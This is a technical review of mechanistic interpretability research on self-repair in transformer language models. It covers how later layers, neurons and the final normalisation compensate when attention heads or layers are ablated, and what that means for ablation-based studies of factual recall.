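The output stays the same in both cases, and $f$ rises by 2 in both. Measuring how much a later component changes therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms either. The value of $f$ in the normal run can, because it is negative under erasure and zero under self-repair. By this standard, attention layer 20 resembles the self-repair function and the late MLP layers resemble erasure. (Elsewhere, "self-repair" covers both mechanisms, since both restore part of an ablated component's direct effect.)

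Cancellation is usually partial in practice. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Measured self-repair is therefore $0.7x$, or 70% of the direct effect, even though no spare component is involved.

Which measurement better estimates a component's importance also depends on the mechanism. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the early component's net contribution to the answer was always $0.3x$, which the total effect measures correctly and the direct effect overstates. If a backup had replaced the lost output instead, the early component would have been contributing $x$ in the normal run, and the total effect would understate that contribution. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs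 to the original layer or to the parts that compensate for it.

More recent work suggests that cancellation between layers is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of layer outputs over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). The next layer's correction was also stronger when the previous layer's contribution was larger, so ablating one layer should weaken the correction that follows it.

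This makes it more plausible that erasure is an ordinary part of how models work, but the two studies measured different things. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors and found cancellation mainly between neighbours, most clearly in the first two thirds of the layers. McGrath and colleagues tracked a single token's logit and found that MLP layers near the end of the model reduced it.

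### Compensation across all the prompts

McGrath and colleagues then repeated the analysis for every layer and all 1,209 prompts. For an ablated attention layer $k$ in a model with $L$ layers, they defined the compensatory effect as the total change in the direct effects of everything after it:

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta \text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta \text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l).$$

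The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP comes after its attention. The sum has no separate term for the final normalisation.

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance, so the later layers' response was highly predictable from the ablated layer's direct effect. The 92% does not measure how much of the logit the later layers restored. If they always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

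The slope of the line shows how much the later layers restored. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablation still lowered the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues estimate that changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by about 0.6.

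The paper attributes the 92% figure to the Hydra effect, but its breakdown points to a different mechanism. Changes in attention layers mattered more after early ablations, and the balance shifted towards MLP layers as the ablated layer got deeper. At layer 23, almost the entire response came from MLP layers cancelling less (anti-erasure). If the Hydra effect means that a later attention layer contributes more, the 92% figure is mainly evidence of anti-erasure. The 70% figure combines the two mechanisms, so it isn't the share that backup layers restored.

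A layer that cancels a fixed share of an earlier signal would produce this near-linear relationship without detecting damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general works roughly this way.

McGrath and colleagues find the slope somewhat reassuring for automated ablation studies, because compensation is usually incomplete and ablating an important layer therefore still has a measurable effect. But they warn that ranking layers by total effect misrepresents how the intact model works, and that the more important layers may be the ones most robust to ablation.

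The 70% figure may not hold for other models. Gupta and colleagues studied the name task in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. When ablating the heads that retrieve the name removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored only about 0.12. The share restored can therefore vary greatly with model size, even within one family. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of McGrath and colleagues, who used a different task and chose different components.

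### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small came from dropout. A model that relies on one component for a task will do badly whenever dropout switches that component off, so training should favour models that still work without it. This was a natural explanation for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained with a dropout rate of 0.1.

DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or two related methods, layer dropout and stochastic depth, which skip whole layers during training. The model still compensated for ablations, and McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

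Some indirect evidence suggests that dropout adds redundancy. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT, an older language model, with and without dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned. One editing method, MEND, succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, worked about equally well in both. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. They did not test how the models respond to ablation, so the copies may be simple redundancy without self-repair.

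Dropout may even weaken one form of compensation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families where Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation between adjacent layers, which they tentatively attribute to the dropout in both designs. Two families are weak evidence, and dropout can't prevent cancellation altogether, because GPT-2 small contains the copy suppression heads described earlier. A direct test would be to train models that differ only in dropout and compare their self-repair.

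If dropout isn't necessary, it is unclear why compensation develops. It protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use, which looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come during training. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model that can cope with the loss will learn better. They call this "natural dropout" but stress that it is a conjecture, and they report no evidence that components break in this way.

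Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation that doesn't depend on damage during training. Their iterative inference hypothesis is that many layers can do similar work, and each improves on the prediction that earlier layers have built up. If an early head fails to do its part, the information that would have activated it is still in the residual stream, where a later head can use it. Under this hypothesis, the spare capacity isn't wasted, because the later heads do the same work on other text. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text without ablation, as the hypothesis predicts. They regard this hypothesis as speculative too.

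### From factual recall to overrides

McGrath and colleagues tested the ability to complete a fact learned in training, which override studies attribute to a memory process. Some of those studies use the same dataset, CounterFact. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) takes CounterFact records that a model completes correctly and uses the false answer in each record as the competing answer. Yu and colleagues also tested their attention heads on CounterFact, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". The override studies mainly add a false statement to the prompt to supply a competing answer.

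Compensation at the rate found in the Chinchilla model could easily hide a memory component in such a study. Suppose the memorised answer leads the prompt's answer by 1 logit, and one attention layer contributes 2 logits to the memorised answer. Without compensation, ablating the layer would put the memorised answer 1 logit behind. If later layers restored 70% of the lost 2 logits and the logit for the prompt's answer stayed the same, the memorised answer would still lead by 0.4. A researcher who looked only at the model's answer would conclude that the layer was not responsible for it.

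But McGrath and colleagues did not show that compensation works this way under conflict, because none of their prompts contained a competing answer. They also tracked only the logit of the model's top-ranked token, whereas compensation under conflict could change the logits of both answers.

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top token, and lower it less when the attention layers promoting that token are ablated. If these MLP layers do the same when the prompt contradicts the model's memory, they will cancel part of the support for whichever answer wins. Ablation would then tend to understate the effect of the components promoting the winning answer more than the effect of those promoting the losing one. Testing this would require ablating both groups of components on the same conflicting prompts and tracking the logits of both answers.

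Layers are also too coarse for most claims about overrides. An attention layer can contain both heads that promote the memorised answer and heads that promote the prompt's answer, so ablating the layer measures only their combined effect. McGrath and colleagues did not examine individual heads, and they list as an open question whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

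## Compensation for single heads on ordinary text

The experiments so far removed groups of heads or whole layers on prompts of one kind. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one attention head at a time while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families processed ordinary text. The text came from The Pile, the large, varied dataset used to train Pythia. For Pythia-1B, their main example, they used one million tokens.

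Ordinary text has no question and no pair of candidate answers, so they treated the actual next token at each position as the right answer. They compared each head's direct effect on that token's logit with the total effect of resample-ablating the head. They measured every logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

### Repair is common but uneven

For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablating the head alone lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, on average across the whole text.

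Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens mainly reflects text on which the head has little direct effect. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on those tokens. Repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. The amount restored differed widely between heads in the same layer.

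Compensation varied even more between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. The model appeared to compensate for two of the heads on average, but on some tokens it restored far less than the head's direct effect, and on others far more. When it restored more than the direct effect, it predicted the next token better without the head. The other two heads showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the damage from removing them. One of these, head 20.14, often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the model compensated almost completely for its loss.

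By contrast, McGrath and colleagues found that a straight line predicted most of the compensation at their best layer. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that single heads would give cleaner results than whole layers, but they concluded that no rule such as "later layers restore 70%" holds and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

This variation matters for override studies because an average can hide different responses to the same ablation. Suppose a memory head adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London on every prompt, and when the head is removed, later parts of the model restore half of this on average. They might restore 1 logit on every prompt, or 2 logits on half of the prompts and none on the rest. If the lead was 1.5 logits before the ablation, removing the head would never change the answer in the first case, but would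 change it on half of the prompts in the second. A researcher could then mistake a difference in repair for a difference in what the head does.

These measurements cover only the repair of direct effects, so they can't show whether the model compensates for losing a head that affects the output mainly through later heads.

### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repair. But Pythia-1B also showed repair for heads in its last layer. No heads come after these, and the last MLP cannot compensate for them because the attention heads and the MLP in each layer of a Pythia model receive the same input. Only $\sigma$, the factor by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, can still change.

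Suppose that ablating a last-layer head changes the final stream from $r$ to $r + \Delta H$ and the normalisation factor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. If $w$ is the direction that belongs to the right token, then, leaving out constant terms, its new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta H)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right).$$

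Here $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = w \cdot \Delta H / \sigma$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the change in the logit that the model already had, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly enlarged. Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$, which simplifies to

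$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right).$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the factor so that $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Self-repair is then $0.02 \times 11.5 = 0.23$ logits. The 2% change in scale restores almost half of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

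The factor shrinks because a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. If the head writes $h$ and everything else adds up to $u$, the squared length of the stream is

$$|u + h|^2 = |u|^2 + 2\,u \cdot h + |h|^2.$$

Removing $h$ leaves $|u|^2$. When $h$ and $u$ are aligned, $u \cdot h$ is positive, so the stream becomes shorter, and dividing by a smaller factor enlarges what remains. This alignment is especially likely on the tokens that Rushing and Nanda selected, because if a head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably promote it too.

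They measured this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they picked because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect, the factor shrank on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The algebra suggests that this order arises because zero ablation puts nothing in place of $h$, whereas a resampled output adds some length of its own even if it is unrelated to the rest of the stream. These percentages don't measure how much of the logit was restored.

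Zero-ablating another last-layer head of the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token. But for one head in GPT-2 small, the three kinds of ablation changed the factor by similar amounts, so the difference between them depends on the head.

### How much normalisation restores

To estimate the contribution of normalisation, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair on each token, then divided the remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on that token. Very small direct effects made some of these ratios extreme, so they clipped the ratios to between 0 and 100% before averaging. The average was around 30% for many layers.

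The paper treats this figure as a rough sign that the effect exists. Because values are limited to between 0 and 100%, the figure could partly reflect normalisation restoring more than the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes calls it a share of self-repair. If a model restores 60% of a direct effect and normalisation restores 30%, normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

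Normalisation matters much less when researchers measure the difference between two answers. Suppose that Warsaw has a logit of 12 and London has 9, and that a head supplies 0.5 logits of Warsaw's lead. With the same ratio of 1.02, normalisation restores $0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05$ logits of the lead, compared with 0.23 logits for Warsaw's own score. It also can't change which answer wins, because it multiplies both scores by the same positive number. (This applies only to the final normalisation. Each layer also normalises its own input, which can change what that layer writes.)

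Later studies that measured differences between answers found smaller effects. In six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation restored 1% to 15% of the direct contribution they removed on the name task. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. The tasks and ablations also differ, but the choice of measure probably explains part of the gap between these results and the 30% estimate.

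Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much normalisation distorts the usual calculation of direct effects. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they calculated the direct effect with $\sigma$ held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recalculated $\sigma$ and measured the change in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences from The Pile, the two results differed by 49% of the average size of the effect with $\sigma$ recalculated (95% interval 30% to 66%).

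This 49% combines errors in both directions, so it isn't a repair rate. It does suggest that normalisation matters across ordinary text, whereas Rushing and Nanda's estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a constant instead of the changing factor, which slightly reduced their accuracy. The discrepancy in GPT-2 small then fell to zero, as it must algebraically. They didn't measure self-repair in these models, but anyone who did could rule out normalisation as a cause.

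Rushing and Nanda regard repair by normalisation as a side effect of ablation, but the normalisation factor may still have a function in an undamaged model. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" that affect all logits about equally and seem to adjust the model's confidence through this factor. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating three of these neurons worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

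### Neurons that cancel less

MLP layers can also respond when a head before the last layer is ablated. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers partly cancel earlier outputs and cancel less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda later looked for the individual neurons responsible.

They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, then found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. This is anti-erasure, as in their earlier example of a component that cancels 70% of another's contribution.

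The last MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the right token's logit on these tokens. A researcher who measured only the layer's total effect would miss the neurons inside it that lowered that logit.

The ablation shows that the neuron's output depends on the head. The neuron's negative contribution alone doesn't prove erasure, because an earlier component could be driving both the head and the neuron, in which case the neuron would keep lowering the logit after the head was removed.

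Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the top few neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer could often account for the vast majority of that layer's repair. The top neuron alone, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in more than 40% of cases.

Looking only at the top few neurons can give too simple a picture, however. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly changed, while the other 40% made small changes that largely cancelled out. Anti-erasure also explained the repair less well in Llama-7B than in the three smaller models they examined. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron typically had a negative contribution before the ablation.

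The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where the model best compensated for head 10.11 and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of those tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with "suppression neurons", each of which lowers the probability of a group of related tokens. If this is right, the neurons that oppose "Warsaw" may have no role when the disputed answer is a sport or a company. The neurons found on one set of facts may therefore not explain the compensation on another.

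### Larger and newer models

More recent studies cover larger models, but most of them use narrower tasks. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from the name-retrieving heads in six Pythia models and traced the response over 2,000 new prompts. All figures are in logits, and a negative fall means that the margin grew:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by copy suppressors | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP layers | Restored by normalisation | Fall in margin |
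|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, whereas the two largest restored about 32% of what they had lost. Weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model, but other heads accounted for nearly all of it in the 1B and 1.4B models, even though all three had the same training data in the same order.

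Backup heads in the largest model, Pythia-12B, still respond, although the net response of other heads was only 0.071 logits. When Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of the heads with the most helpful responses from changing their outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30 logits. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in larger models, but haven't tested this. These results don't show that larger models repair less on ordinary text, because all the prompts came from the name task.

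Compensation can also occur within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores in small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. A head converts its scores for earlier positions into weights that sum to 1, so removing one position raises the weights of the others. If the prompt mentions "London" twice, blocking the head's attention to one mention can shift its attention to the other and leave its output almost unchanged.

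Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to name mover head 9.9 while fine-tuning the model on the name task. Self-repair grew steadily at first, then changed abruptly. This is an initial result for one head, but it suggests that a repair rate measured in a base model may not hold after fine-tuning.

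Patrawala and colleagues did use ordinary text, and found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other. They also removed a layer's output from the input to the next layer. The next layer's output then often pointed partly in the same direction as the removed output, as a backup's would, most clearly in early layers. They caution that removing a whole layer's output creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that this response may be unrelated to the usual cancellation. They also found that the cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model from 2024, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

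### The iterative inference hypothesis

Normalisation and anti-erasure explain how a logit can recover, but not why later heads can often do what an earlier head does. Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis mentioned earlier, in which each layer improves on the prediction so far. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2017 and 2018 on residual networks, where each layer also adds its output to a running sum.

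According to the hypothesis, an early component in the name task writes a signal into the residual stream that the model needs in order to copy a name. The first head to respond copies the name and also writes a signal that the task is complete, so later heads do little. Ablating that head would remove the completion signal, and a later head would copy the name instead.

Rushing and Nanda tested part of this by adding a head's output to the stream the head reads, then running the head again. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, contributed less the second time. One was head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, whose contribution fell further as they added more of its output. This would be expected if the output contains a sign that the task is complete. But other heads were self-reinforcing and contributed more, which is harder to explain with this hypothesis.

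In a second test, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to copy names, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. However, this skips every component between the two groups, which amounts to zero-ablating them all at once, so the test has the usual problems of zero ablation.

Other studies offer indirect support. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from language models or swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. That would be surprising if each layer depended on a precise result from the one before. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that applying some layers repeatedly, without retraining the model, gives small but consistent gains in accuracy. Such gains are plausible if those layers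 refine a prediction.

*Is One Layer Enough?* also counts self-repair as support for the hypothesis. This evidence is weaker here, because Rushing and Nanda proposed the hypothesis to explain self-repair.

There is also evidence against the view that the stream simply improves step by step. Lad and colleagues interpret their own results as four distinct stages of processing, with refinement in only some of them. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often write material that the next layer removes. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly.

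Rushing and Nanda note that some important heads don't seem to be repairable. Their examples are previous-token heads, which copy information from the token just before, and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They suggest that such basic tasks may have dedicated heads, and that other tasks, such as what the S-inhibition heads do in the name circuit, may be too complex for many layers to duplicate.

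The exception for induction heads could bias a comparison between memory and context. If a model copies "London" from the prompt through induction heads and recalls "Warsaw" through heads whose loss later layers can compensate for, ablation will understate the memory heads' contribution more than the context heads'. Rushing and Nanda call their observation about induction heads anecdotal, so researchers would need to measure repair in each group before relying on it.

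## Is compensation triggered by damage or always running?

If a later component contributes more after an earlier one is ablated, the damage may have triggered the increase. But the later component may also adjust to the earlier one's signal all the time, contributing more when that signal is weak and less when it is strong. The increase after ablation would then be its usual response to an unusually large drop in the signal.

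Ahmad and colleagues argue for this second explanation in an October 2026 preprint. They think self-repair comes from a fixed coupling between components in the intact model, so ablation reveals the coupling without recruiting anything new. To test this, they changed a signal in steps instead of only deleting it, and measured how later parts of the model responded at each step.

### Paired statements in four models

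The prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. The true statements come from Known-Facts, a set of 1,209 records released with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. McGrath and colleagues also used 1,209 prompts, so they may have used the same facts. Ahmad and colleagues made a false version of each true statement by substituting another answer of the same type. For example, a true statement that an athlete plays baseball might be changed to say football.

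They tested instruction-tuned versions of four models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The margin is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

One or two neurons in each model, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

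They then looked for later parts of the model that respond to the core, studying single neurons and similarly small pieces of attention heads and MLP layers. They call each one a direction because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They chose directions whose vectors strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake".

### The dose of an ablation

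Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint of the two is $m = (a + a')/2$, and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation. At a dose of 0, the activation is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing.

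Take a neuron with activation 4 on the prompt and 2 on its partner, so that $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is −2:

| Intervention | $v$ | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap with the partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 |

In this example, mean ablation removes the neuron's information about the verdict, as intended. Zero ablation moves the activation twice as far as the swap does, to a value that neither statement produces. On the partner prompt, where $\Delta$ is 2, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 3. The same ablation can therefore reverse and exaggerate the neuron's signal on one prompt while strengthening it on the other.

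Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If a second pair has activations of 3.6 and 3.4, then $m$ is 3.5 and $\Delta$ is −0.2, so replacing the activation with the same average of 3 gives a dose of −5. The dose is large because the contrast between the two statements is small. In their data, Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

The effect of resample ablation depends on the substitute prompt. When the original prompt is a true statement and the substitute comes from the same task, a true substitute will usually leave the core neuron near its original activation, for a dose of about 1, while a false one will give a dose of about −1. Drawing the substitute at random therefore gives roughly even odds of changing almost nothing or making a full swap.

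This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens. A later component might always respond at the same rate, while the ablation delivers a different dose each time. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on ordinary text, where a prompt has no natural opposite, so the dose is undefined.

### Counterweights and relays

To measure what a later direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues used two interventions:

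1. They set the core to the chosen dose and recorded the margin.
2. They kept the core there and replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose.

The direction's contribution is the fall in the margin between the two runs. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if the direction opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, the contribution includes the direction's effects through later components.

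They found that the contribution changes almost in a straight line with the dose:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight. If $\gamma$ is positive, the contribution falls with the core's signal, and they call it a relay.

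One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral whose output promotes the word "false". Its own value is about −0.39 and its slope is about −0.40, so it lowers the margin by about 0.79 logits in the intact model, where the dose is 1. It lowers the margin by 0.39 when the core is neutral and has almost no effect after a full swap. Its contribution therefore rises by about 0.79 logits between the intact model and the full swap, even though the neuron has only stopped opposing the verdict.

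This is anti-erasure, as in the late MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. Ahmad and colleagues add the claim that the same slope describes the neuron's behaviour at every dose in the natural range, including in the intact model.

### How well the straight line fits

Of the 81 directions that come after a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. This count shows how many directions respond to the core, but not that they respond linearly, because the test covered only the slope.

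To test whether the contributions changed linearly with dose, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance in the new measurements, and the typical error was at most 9% of a direction's range. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed and then switched on abruptly would usually have produced much larger errors.

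However, a quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the straight line's squared error on the new doses. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear. The curvature is small, so the slope is still a fair summary within the natural range.

Outside that range the response levels off, and for most directions the straight line stops fitting just beyond a full swap. The law therefore covers only some ablations, even if every ablation has a dose. In the worked example, zero ablation gives a dose of −3, where the law no longer predicts how large the compensation will be.

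Ahmad and colleagues also found that a direction tended to have a steeper slope if its input weights were more closely aligned with the core's output vector. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. They take this as evidence that the coupling belongs to the trained network and isn't created by their intervention. It is weaker evidence against triggered compensation, because a backup that switched on when the core failed would also need weights that detect the core's output. The alignment predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

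The response also appears in the base versions of the models, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning. In Mistral it is proportionally stronger in the base version, where the compensating directions restored about 24% of the margin that the intervention had removed, compared with 8% to 11% in the tuned version.

### What the experiment leaves out

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their output vectors affect readable words about truth, so the set excludes any compensating direction with no readable vocabulary. In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions had suitable vocabulary, and only 22 of them were tested. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio in whole models. The experiment also covers only one task, with the verdict read from a single token.

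A reliable slope can be very small. When the researchers swapped the core in Llama, the steepest counterweight gained about 0.06 logits per statement, while the margin fell by about 2 logits. In Qwen, the steepest counterweight gained about 2.4 logits, while the margin fell by about 5. The law may accurately describe how Llama's directions respond, but these directions explain little of the whole model's response.

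Ahmad and colleagues' upper limit of 4.5% for repair by normalisation is based on three example neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The 4.5% figure came from a dose of −7, and within the natural range normalisation accounted for no more than 0.6%. Normalisation also can't explain why some directions went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because rescaling doesn't change a sign.

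This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's higher estimate, because they deleted heads, which usually shortens the residual stream vector. A swap replaces the original signal with another, so it need not shorten the vector. Ahmad and colleagues say that anyone who deletes a component should still control for normalisation.

### A negative slope without opposition

A counterweight direction supports or opposes the answer in the intact model depending on the sign of $\text{own} + \gamma$, its contribution at a dose of 1. The sign of $\gamma$ only shows how the contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues describe their counterweights as pushing against the model's answer, which fits the strongest ones but may not fit the others.

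Three directions in Mistral have clearly negative slopes but contribute very differently:

| Direction | Own | $\gamma$ | Intact model (dose 1) | Neutral core (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 |
| Part of head 20, layer 22 | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 |

The neuron in layer 31 pushes against the right verdict, but less so when the core is neutral. The part of head 20 already pushes toward the right verdict and does so more strongly when the core is neutral, so it pushes in the same direction as the core despite its negative slope.

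The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and begins to support the verdict as the core's signal weakens. It looks like a dormant backup, but it also fits the law for a counterweight, because a component can make no net contribution and still respond continuously to another component if its own value and its slope cancel.

### The name task as a second test

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already chosen the components. The core was heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the three name movers. Each of the 300 pairs was a sentence and a copy with the two names exchanged, so a full swap makes the core promote the wrong name.

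Ten heads in the published circuit come after the core and can respond to it:

| Head | Role | $\gamma$ | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
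| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, flat |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected of a copy suppression head. The backup heads matter more to the dispute, and five of the seven backups listed here have a reliable negative slope, though a much shallower one.

As a group, the backups already support the right name in the intact model, and they support it more when the name movers' signal weakens, so a negative slope shouldn't be read as opposition.

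Head 11.10 reads the core largely through head 10.7, which was free to change, and this plausibly explains its curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues added head 10.7 to the core and swapped all three heads together, the response of head 11.10 became almost straight, and its fitted slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. This supports their account, but they made the change after finding the exception. If researchers can always enlarge the core when a response is curved, the law becomes harder to refute.

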